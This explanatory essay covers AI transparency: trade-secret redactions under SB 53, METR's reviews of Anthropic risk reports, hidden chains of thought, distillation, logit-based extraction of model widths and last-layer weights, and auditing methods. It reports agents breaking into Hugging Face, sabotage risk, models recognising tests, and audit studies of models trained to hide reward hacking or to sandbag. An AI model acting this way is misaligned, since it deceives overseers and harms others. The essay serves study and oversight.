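Readers can learn little from a summary of training data about whether a model is dangerous. They rely instead on safety documents, in which a developer explains what harm its model could do, how it tested for that harm and how it tries to prevent it. California has required the largest developers to publish such documents since January 2026. Unlike AB 2013, this law lets developers remove trade secrets before publishing.

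### What California allows

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

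Under SB 53, the developer alone decides what to redact. The law does not require it to send the full document to the state and provides no procedure for contesting a redaction. California's attorney general enforces the law, so the unredacted copy that the developer keeps could become evidence in a lawsuit. But the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect an improper redaction, and such a reason is hard to find without reading the redacted passage.

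*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. Redactions make this harder because an official checking a claim may need the evidence that the company removed. The redaction clause only ensures that the evidence still exists.

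Singer and colleagues say that one of the choices California still has to make is how detailed the frameworks should be. This choice affects redaction, because a developer that can write in general terms will have little to redact. Singer and colleagues also want the state to strengthen its system of outside evaluation. Since finishing their work on the report, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

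SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York, which passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois, which passed SB 315.

### Hattingh's objections

Two weeks before SB 53 became law, Hattingh criticised the redaction rules in bills from California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. All four bills let developers redact trade secrets from their safety frameworks.

He objects that a legitimate redaction can hide exactly what the public needs to know. Suppose a developer invents an efficient new safety test that a competitor could copy from the basic idea alone. The developer could redact the whole procedure and still comply with the law, but readers could not judge whether the test was any good. Lawmakers also cannot easily list the essential details in advance, because a general description of a test is only sometimes enough.

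He also objects that developers can redact information that is not really a trade secret when they have a less acceptable reason for keeping it quiet. If nobody can test the claim of trade secrecy, the law in effect presumes that it is valid.

The bills contained some checks, but Hattingh considered them weak. All four required developers to justify their redactions but did not define a sufficient justification. Outside California, the attorney general could request the full document but did not have to, and the bills did not specify what should happen next. The Michigan and Illinois bills also required a yearly audit, which would have covered compliance with the redaction rules. Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle a disputed claim.

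He proposes two changes. The first is a public-interest exception, under which a developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still withhold such information for security reasons, and the law could name items, such as weights, that the exception does not cover.

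The second change is a way to contest redactions. Developers would send each redaction and the reason for it to the attorney general for review. If the attorney general disagreed with a redaction, the developer could defend it or suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish the corrected document. Other industries already have similar rules. Companies that make hazardous chemicals may have to defend their trade secret claims to the federal government, and members of the public can petition to have a claim challenged.

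SB 53 as enacted includes neither change. Hattingh describes powers for attorneys general and auditors in the New York and Illinois bills, but the laws those states eventually passed might not include those powers.

He thinks the exception is urgent even without the procedure, because rules adopted now affect how much secrecy developers can reasonably expect later, and that expectation matters in takings cases such as xAI's.

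Both proposals apply only to what a developer has written down, which is a weakness. Hattingh notes that developers would still largely decide what goes into a framework, and he counts this in favour of his exception because it limits the burden on them. But a developer that expected to lose a dispute over a redaction could write a vaguer document with nothing to redact. Readers would then be worse off, because a redaction at least shows them where something is missing.

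### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

Few outsiders see both the redacted and unredacted versions of a safety document. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, has seen both versions of several of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic arranged this voluntarily.

Anthropic first tried this arrangement with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR the full report and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions.

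According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how one generation of models differs from the next, and the state of its internal research. METR asked four questions about them:

- What did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Are the reasons it gave in public sound?
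- Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and society's interest in transparency?
- Do any of them affect METR's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the redacted passages fit these reasons and that publishing them would plausibly help competitors. It thought publication would benefit the public little and might make people less safe. It also confirmed that the public version marked every redaction where it occurred.

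One group of redactions did matter to METR's assessment. Anthropic argued partly that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and that Opus 4.1 was not dramatically more capable than Opus 4. Part of the evidence was an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with improvements in method. METR used this information to decide whether the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added to the public report that it had shared such an estimate. It kept the figures secret, which METR thought was appropriate.

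A redaction can therefore be justified and still remove something important, which is the tension Hattingh describes. His public interest exception might have required Anthropic to publish the estimate, depending on how much the public needs to know to be "reasonably" informed. Anthropic withheld both the method and the size of the improvement.

METR could not verify the estimate directly. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the models, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It interviewed only one before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies.

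The review did correct one mistake. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to leave things out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. Comparing the redacted and unredacted versions would not have revealed the mistake, because Anthropic itself was unaware of it.

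### Five missing passages

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages and marked each with a footnote. It labelled four "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons".

METR had reservations about two of the labels. One of the four passages contained no intellectual property, although METR agreed it was commercially sensitive. METR would also have added "operational security" to the public safety label. METR thought publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside.

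This is weak evidence of the overclaiming that Hattingh fears. Anthropic claimed too much in its label for one passage in five, but METR still thought it had a good reason to withhold that passage. METR did not decide whether any of the passages met the legal definition of a trade secret, which is a ground for redaction under SB 53. Commercially sensitive information does not always meet that definition.

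The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, and its main criticisms concerned public evidence. For example, Anthropic relied heavily on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But according to Anthropic's system card, which is also public, five of them had at first thought this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

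METR also criticised Anthropic for not investigating how often the model recognised that it was being tested. Such recognition could make the model's good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

Later reviews contain less about redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, had no specific redactions to assess. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the report's internal version.

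METR has also worked with several companies at once, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted, so readers can at least identify which conclusions rest on information they cannot see.

### Anthropic's control over the reviews

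Anthropic could also control what METR wrote about its reports:

| METR's review | Anthropic's rights over the text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | To review it before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing |
| March 2026 | To redact it or veto publication | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor |
| October 2026 | To redact it or veto publication | Minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, but no redactions and no changed conclusions |
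| November 2026 | To redact non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had done so | METR describes the redactions that mattered to its conclusions |

Some review before publication is reasonable, since METR might reveal a secret by accident. A veto goes further, because a company could use it to suppress criticism that contains no secrets. In March, METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions. Anthropic has since agreed not to block what METR publishes as an embedded evaluator, though it can require redactions in predefined categories, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

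Nothing suggests that the veto made METR's published reviews uncritical. In the March review, METR called two parts of Anthropic's evidence seriously weak, and Anthropic still allowed its publication. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it never came out. This protection works only if the reviewer is free to announce its work.

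METR accepts no payment for these assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them. It depends on companies for this access, which they can refuse next time.

METR's work resembles the procedure Hattingh wants an attorney general to follow. METR receives the redactions and the reasons for them, assesses them against a standard and suggests ways to tell the public more. Anthropic followed at least one of its suggestions. But METR can only make recommendations, and developers do not have to request a review if they expect it to be hostile.

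### When the redacted findings were the important ones

The early reviews might suggest that redactions rarely matter. An assessment that METR published in November 2026 is a counterexample.

METR was studying how much Anthropic's AI systems speed up the company's own research. If AI improves AI quickly enough, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic gave METR the private version of its August report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

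METR published a longer study of the acceleration alongside this review. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that "some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted".

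Anthropic plausibly has a strong commercial reason for this redaction, because an analysis of what is holding back its research could show a rival where to invest. But readers need the same analysis to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Without it, they have METR's conclusion and know that important evidence is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning on this point.

The difference from the earlier reviews probably comes from their subjects. A report on whether a model might sabotage its developer can rely mostly on the model's behaviour, which Anthropic can describe without explaining how it trained the model. A report on how fast a company's research is progressing is about the company's methods and plans, so the evidence of risk and the commercial secrets are largely the same information. Reuters reported in October 2026, citing a person familiar with past dealings with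 the laboratories, that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

### The Hugging Face report

In July 2026, AI agents powered by OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, investigated the agents' behaviour and published a report in August. OpenAI could redact the report, although outsiders wrote it.

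According to Reuters, OpenAI removed non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings.

Unusually, they also admitted that they worried a report could deter developers from inviting outside investigators after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced their decisions while drafting, editing and redacting.

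There is a reasonable case for taking this into account. OpenAI had let the investigators in voluntarily, and if companies learned that an invitation led to a damaging report, they might not allow an outside investigation of the next incident. A slightly gentler report could be worth it if it led to several more investigations. But readers cannot tell how much gentler the report became, because nothing marks the sentences an author has softened. Emphasis and tone affect how serious an incident seems, especially to people who read only the summary.

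This problem does not depend on trade secrets. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An investigator with a legal right to enter would have much less reason to worry about being invited back. Singer and colleagues argue that California must make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents to the government, but they do not call for a right to enter.

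Incomplete access was a separate difficulty. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They praised the access they eventually received. If they had stopped after two days, their report would have relied on less complete records and might have contained no redactions on that point.

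The episode reveals less about redaction than METR's reviews of Anthropic, in which METR described the missing passages and judged whether Anthropic's reasons were good. The account of the Hugging Face report shows that OpenAI made redactions and that the authors stood by their conclusions, but not whether each redaction was justified. OpenAI told Reuters that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether major redactions were made.

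### Reading the public version

If every redaction in a report is marked and an outsider confirms this, the reader knows that the visible text is what the developer wrote. If the outsider also says that the redactions did not affect its conclusions, the reader has some reason to think that they hide nothing disastrous. This depends on trusting the outsider. One reason to trust METR is that it had several chances to endorse Anthropic's evidence without criticism and did not.

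However, readers cannot treat an outsider's agreement as independent proof. METR agreed that the first report applied to Opus 4.1, but it relied on redacted information, including an estimate it could not check.

The redactions also don't show everything that a reviewer knows and the public does not. Before its March 2026 review, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers never appeared in Anthropic's report. METR dropped one objection after Anthropic privately explained why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, but the explanation itself was not made public.

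Some private answers were less favourable to Anthropic. It told METR that one set of experiments on how well the model could carry out a suspicious task unnoticed had problems with its method. The model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments contained mistakes. METR was able to publish the general point, but it did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each of these answers in its own report.

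A developer may also leave information out before redaction begins. Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model read internal documents and write a review of the August 2026 report. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the review described the report as mostly candid but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that the report left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. Readers know about the missing incident only because Anthropic chose to publish the review.

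A developer can also leave out a problem because it does not know about it. The same iXBT article reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated the model's answers. A setting meant only for Anthropic's staff had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the company's monitoring systems recorded nothing. Anthropic later searched the roughly 133 million conversations that had passed through these platforms and found no clear malicious use.

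Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published while the fault was still present, did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. Comparing the full report with the public one would not have exposed the fault, because Anthropic did not discover it until April. An outsider would have had to examine the filters or the raw conversations to find it.

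## Why are weights, activations and raw reasoning closed to outsiders?

Anthropic could remove five passages from a risk report and publish the rest. Sharing part of a model safely is much harder, because the weights are the product and other internal information can help someone reconstruct them.

### A file that works without its maker

A thief who has a model's weights needs only the hardware to run it, without having to build the model as they would from a stolen document about training methods. Neither leak can be undone, but a stolen model is a more lasting problem because it keeps working as well as it did on the day of the theft, even after newer models overtake it. The developer cannot switch it off, correct it or see what people use it for. The thief can also change it. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely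 undid a language model's safety training.

Casper and colleagues explain that withholding a model's weights from auditors is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop someone from reconstructing the model. An auditor who sees a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose much risk, but one who sees the result of multiplying weights by activations might be able to work out the weights. The developer therefore has to consider what each piece of information reveals in combination with the others. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure that would let a developer object to an auditor's specific request and have someone else settle the dispute.

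### How a model's scores reveal its width

In 2024, two groups of researchers showed that ordinary customers had been receiving more internal information than developers intended.

A language model chooses its next token by giving a score to every token in its vocabulary. Just before this step, it has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*. The length of this list is the model's hidden width, *d*. The last layer multiplies the list by a table of weights, *W*, to produce the scores, *z*:

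*z* = *Wh*

*W* has a row for each token and *d* columns. A large model might have 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary but a width, *d*, of only a few thousand. The model therefore calculates each set of 100,000 scores from a few thousand numbers, so all the possible sets of scores lie in a space of at most *d* dimensions.

Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four words. The rows of *W* are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog", (1, 1) for "fish" and (2, −1) for "bird". Four inputs produce these scores:

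| Input | *h* (hidden) | cat | dog | fish | bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| D | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The scores for C are twice those for A plus three times those for B. The scores for D are three times those for A plus those for B. Any further input will also produce a mixture of A's and B's scores, because the model has only two hidden numbers. Someone who sees enough sets of scores can therefore conclude that the width is 2 without seeing *h* or *W*.

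The model then converts its scores into probabilities. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) prove that the same limit applies to these probabilities, some of which developers were offering to customers as a useful feature.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this to find the widths of two older OpenAI models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), which OpenAI confirmed. For less than $20, they also recovered the weights of each model's last layer, apart from an unknown mathematical transformation. Finlayson and colleagues estimated a width of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo, a newer OpenAI model. Their measurements suggested 4,600 to 4,650, but they settled on a lower figure because they thought errors had inflated the result and because developers usually choose a power of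 two.

Width is a clue to a model's total size, which OpenAI had declined to publish for GPT-4. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters. The total could be much higher if a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many do.

The leak exposed only a small part of each model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get beyond the last layer, though *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) has since examined what the scores reveal about the layer beneath it. Finlayson and colleagues argue that a rival could not use the width to copy a model or improve its own. Developers had more reason to worry about what later research might recover than about what had already leaked.

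Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. The obvious fixes also remove features customers use, such as adjusting the scores to stop a model from using certain words. By July 2025, Microsoft listed both the probabilities and this adjustment as unavailable with OpenAI's reasoning models on its cloud service, without giving a reason.

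When developers close this kind of leak, outsiders also lose a way to verify developers' claims without seeing the weights or asking permission. Finlayson and colleagues found that the space a model's scores occupy works like a signature. In their tests on an open model, even consecutive versions from the same training run had different signatures. A customer could use this to notice that a developer had changed a model without announcing it, or an auditor could check that the model on sale was the one they had tested. The check is not foolproof, because a company that had secretly built its product on someone else's model could retrain it slightly to change the signature.

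### Hidden chains of thought

The largest American developers guard the chain of thought almost as carefully as model internals, even though it is only text. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it charged customers for reasoning they could not see. ChatGPT users got a summary of it.

OpenAI cited user experience, "competitive advantage" and the possibility of monitoring the reasoning when it explained why it hides o1's raw reasoning from users (quoted in Willison, 2024, *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*). It wanted to be able to check the reasoning for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. It said this would work only if the model could write freely, so it could not train the model to follow company policy in its reasoning. The raw reasoning might then contain material that OpenAI did not want users to see.

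This is a reasonable argument for hiding the text from the public, but it does not apply to an evaluator looking for the same warning signs. OpenAI's argument also depends on the reasoning being "faithful and legible", meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer and people can understand it. If the reasoning is not faithful, an evaluator who reads it may still miss the real cause of an answer.

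OpenAI did not explain what it meant by competitive advantage. Willison took it to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop. He disliked the decision because he builds software on these models and could no longer see how they had handled a complicated request. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, makes a similar complaint about AI agents. The chain of thought often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and a user who cannot see it may not notice until the agent has done some damage.

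### Copying a model from its outputs

Willison's reading was probably right. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique legitimate but objects to competitors using it on Claude without permission. A competitor that does so gets a different model with some of Claude's abilities, at a fraction of the cost of developing them, but does not get Claude's weights.

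In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its accusations in September involved almost 200 million exchanges, according to Cadena 3's *Informe de Anthropic revela ataques de destilación por parte de empresas chinas*. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic named at least seven developers and attributed 151 million of the exchanges to Alibaba. These are one company's allegations about its competitors, and copying is hard to prove from the outside. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that independent researchers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 sometimes wrote text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude and GPT models, but said they could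 not establish that distillation was the cause.

Developers protect against this kind of copying mainly with contracts and technical barriers, such as hiding the reasoning, because trade secret law is probably not the best protection. Anthropic, for example, complained that the companies had broken its terms of service and its regional restrictions on Claude. A model's answer is not secret from the customer who receives it, and trade secret law generally allows reverse engineering.

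Hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective, because the reasoning often contains useful steps that the answer leaves out. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained copies of the same smaller model on different material from a stronger one. The baseline copies learned from what users normally see, which is the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's use of tools. Other copies also had the exact reasoning, and O'Shei reports that they learned more about cybersecurity than those with only summaries. OpenAI ran the experiment and had an interest in its outcome, but the result is plausible.

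OpenAI put more emphasis on safety in 2026 than on competition. A model trained on another model's answers to harmless programming questions may gain skills that are also useful for cyberattacks, without the safeguards that limit how the original uses them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has defended this kind of training, called distillation, as important to open-source AI, and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. Meta has released the weights of many of its models.

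Outsiders have sometimes recovered hidden reasoning. In August 2026, the researchers who studied Kimi K3 disclosed a weakness that exposed reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and the companies have since addressed it. OpenAI fixed another weakness on 23 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. OpenAI says that in its own tests, simulated attackers recovered protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0% of attempts, and from the better protected GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.2%.

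In late 2026, who can read the reasoning depends mainly on the type of model:

| Reader | What they can see |
|---|---|
| A customer using OpenAI's models through its programming interface | Optional summaries |
| A Claude user | A summary of the model's thinking |
| Someone running an open-weight reasoning model | The full text |
| An outside evaluator of a closed model | Whatever the developer agrees to show them |

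*What Is Reasoning*, a software developer's blog post from August 2026, observes that the reasoning of open-weight models can be long and confusing. A summary may therefore help an ordinary user more than the full text would, but an evaluator needs to know what the summary left out.

Fear of copying is a weak reason for keeping raw reasoning from evaluators. Anthropic alleges copying that involved millions of exchanges, but an evaluator could learn a lot from a few thousand and would normally sign an agreement not to train a model on them.

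### What can an auditor miss from the outside?

Casper and colleagues consider black-box access inadequate mainly because a model has far too many possible inputs for an auditor to test them all. Suppose a model fails dangerously on one input in a million. An auditor who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, but a service that answers ten million requests a day would produce it about ten times a day. In practice, auditors try inputs they think might cause trouble rather than random ones, so they can miss a failure that nobody thought of.

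Black-box access also prevents an auditor from studying the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor may not be able to tell whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters if someone later steals the model without the filter. A developer that knows which tests an auditor will use could also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

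White-box access makes several other methods possible:

| Method | How it works | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Guided attacks | The auditor calculates how small changes to an input would affect the output, and uses this to search for inputs that cause a failure | Finds failures faster, including ones set off by strings of text that look like nonsense to a person |
| Attacks on activations | The auditor changes the model's intermediate values instead of its input | Can expose failures that are hard to trigger with text, such as deliberately hidden behaviour |
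| Interpretability | The auditor looks for concepts and mechanisms inside the model | Gives evidence about what the model knows and why it behaves as it does |
| Fine-tuning | The auditor trains the model a little further | Reveals harmful abilities that safety training has suppressed |

Casper and colleagues use flattery as an example of what interpretability can add to an audit. An auditor might want to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. The auditor can collect conversations in which the model treats both groups alike, but the next conversation might be different. An auditor with access to the activations can also test whether any classifier can tell a conservative user from a liberal one by reading them. If none can, the model is much less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

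The evidence would still not be conclusive, because a better classifier might find something the first one missed. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect and still under development. Their argument is strongest for fine-tuning and guided attacks, which can produce a failure that anyone can see. An auditor who looks inside a model and finds nothing has weaker evidence, because nobody yet knows how to read most of a model's internals.

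OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without giving them the weights, and auditors could use other white-box methods through similar controlled interfaces.

Developers have resisted closer inspection. While lobbying the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that other methods, such as testing a system's inputs and outputs, would always be better ways to verify its performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

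### The case for testing from the outside

Cen and Alur give a better argument for black-box access. They point out that the same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many different models, depending on how the developer uses it. An auditor who reads about how a model was made may therefore find warning signs but cannot be sure how it behaves. Testing the model itself, which Cen and Alur compare to crash-testing a car, gives concrete evidence about the system that people will use.

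This is a good reason to prefer testing a model to reading about it, but it does not favour black-box over white-box access. An auditor with the weights also examines the actual model and can run every black-box test, which in Cen and Alur's comparison means being able to both crash the car and inspect every component.

Their other arguments do support testing from the outside. It protects proprietary technology and costs less, and auditors can use the same test on different models and keep using it after a developer changes the architecture. A regulator with a small budget and hundreds of systems to check might reasonably prefer a simple test of all of them to a detailed study of three.

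Their claim that black-box test results are guaranteed to match how an AI system behaves in practice looks weaker now than it did in 2024. They contrast AI systems with human recruiters, who can behave better than usual during an audit, but a model that recognises a test might do the same, a possibility METR raised about Claude Opus 4.6. Access to the model's activations or raw reasoning could help an auditor find out whether this is happening.

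The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that an auditor may also need the model's probabilities or help from related open models, but they think access to everything a developer has is often unnecessary. They propose first deciding what an audit should establish and how much error is acceptable, then working out what access that requires. For example, an auditor may only need to submit enough applications to estimate how often a hiring program rejects women, but would need much more access to show that a model has no hidden ability to help with a biological weapon.

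### Studying open models instead

Outside interpretability researchers cannot do most of their work without a model's weights, so they use models whose developers have released the weights. Casper and colleagues note that most academic work on evaluating AI has historically used open models. Research they cite provides evidence that language models represent space and time internally, and that some networks represent something like the difference between true and false statements.

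These researchers also want to know about the closed models that most people use. Whether a finding also applies to those models depends on its subject.

Methods developed on open models can work well on closed ones. Carlini and colleagues first tested their technique for estimating a model's width on six open models whose widths were known. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768 because the model barely used some of its dimensions. The technique then worked on all five OpenAI models they tried. It depended only on the last layer, which is similar in most language models. A method that depends on an unusual feature of one open model might not work at all on a closed one.

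Some weaknesses also carry over from open models to closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that researchers used an open model to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Auditors can find some weaknesses in a closed model this way, but a model that resists these attacks may still be vulnerable to one designed for it.

Findings about where a model stores a concept, or which of its components produce a behaviour, are the least likely to apply directly to another model. The weights differ, so a researcher would have to look for the equivalent components, which may not exist. Two models can differ greatly even if they share the same data or architecture, so Cen and Alur's point about training also applies here.

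Another limitation is that open models lag behind closed ones. If new capabilities reach open models within a year, as Epoch AI expects, outsiders can study many of them fairly soon. But a developer may have been selling the first model with a dangerous ability for several months before outsiders can examine a similar one.

### What developers reveal about their own models

Developers can study the internals of their own closed models, and some, including Anthropic, publish what they find. Readers can learn a lot from this work, but without access to the model they cannot repeat an experiment on Claude's activations or check whether the published examples are typical. OpenAI's distillation experiment has the same limitation, because outsiders do not have the exact reasoning OpenAI used.

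The work on model widths shows how a developer can let researchers study a closed model while controlling what they publish. OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to test five of its models and confirmed that all five widths they found were correct. They published the widths of three models that OpenAI had retired and, at OpenAI's request, withheld those of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. They also did not try to recover the last layer of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, in order to protect those models' weights. In the same month, Finlayson and colleagues independently published an estimated width of 4,096 for a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, without confirmation from OpenAI.

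## Can access to internals make up for missing documentation, or the reverse?

Outsiders often have access to a model's internals or its documentation, but not both. They can download a model's weights but learn almost nothing about its training data, or read a long safety report on a model whose internals they cannot inspect. Sometimes they can use what they have to infer part of what is missing.

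### Four groups of models

Releasing the weights and disclosing the training data are separate decisions, so models fall into roughly four groups:

| Group | Weights | Training data and documentation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Anyone can download them | Anyone can download the data | Ai2's OLMo 2 |
| Open-weight | Anyone can download them | Data mostly undisclosed | DeepSeek's R1 |
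| Closed, partly documented | Closed | Little about the data, but a lot about risks and testing | Anthropic's Claude |
| Closed, almost undocumented | Closed | Almost nothing | Midjourney's image generator |

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, published OLMo 2's weights, data and training recipe, along with snapshots from different points in its training. DeepSeek's R1 is more typical of models with open weights. DeepSeek released both R1 and the model it built R1 from, but Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* that outsiders could only speculate about the data used to turn the earlier model into R1.

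A developer could also publish its data and keep its weights closed, but this has little commercial appeal because it would give rivals material to train on while denying researchers the model.

Developers that release open weights do not reliably provide good documentation. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the five developers with open weights averaged higher scores in 2025 than the eight without, both overall and in every area. But three of the five (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) scored lower than Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, so the other two account for the higher average.

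Some research needs both the weights and the training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) relates how models represent facts internally to how often terms appear in their training data. It uses OLMo and GPT-J, whose training data are public, because counting terms requires access to the data.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover an objective secretly trained into a model. They trained a language model to pursue a form of reward hacking and to conceal that objective. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model.

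*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that the auditors' access varied. It also reports that sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into parts that often match recognisable concepts, could recover the objective, whereas asking the model about it directly never worked under realistic conditions.

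The game showed that outsiders can find a model's hidden objective even when the model does not disclose it when asked. But it was too small to show how often they would succeed. Three of the four attempts succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99% for the true success rate. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. Every team examined a model with a hidden objective, so the game did not measure how often auditors would report one in a model that had none.

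Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included harmless models and gave a single team more access halfway through. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and ran the game in two phases:

| Phase | What the team could do | Time | Models classified correctly |
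|---|---|---|---|
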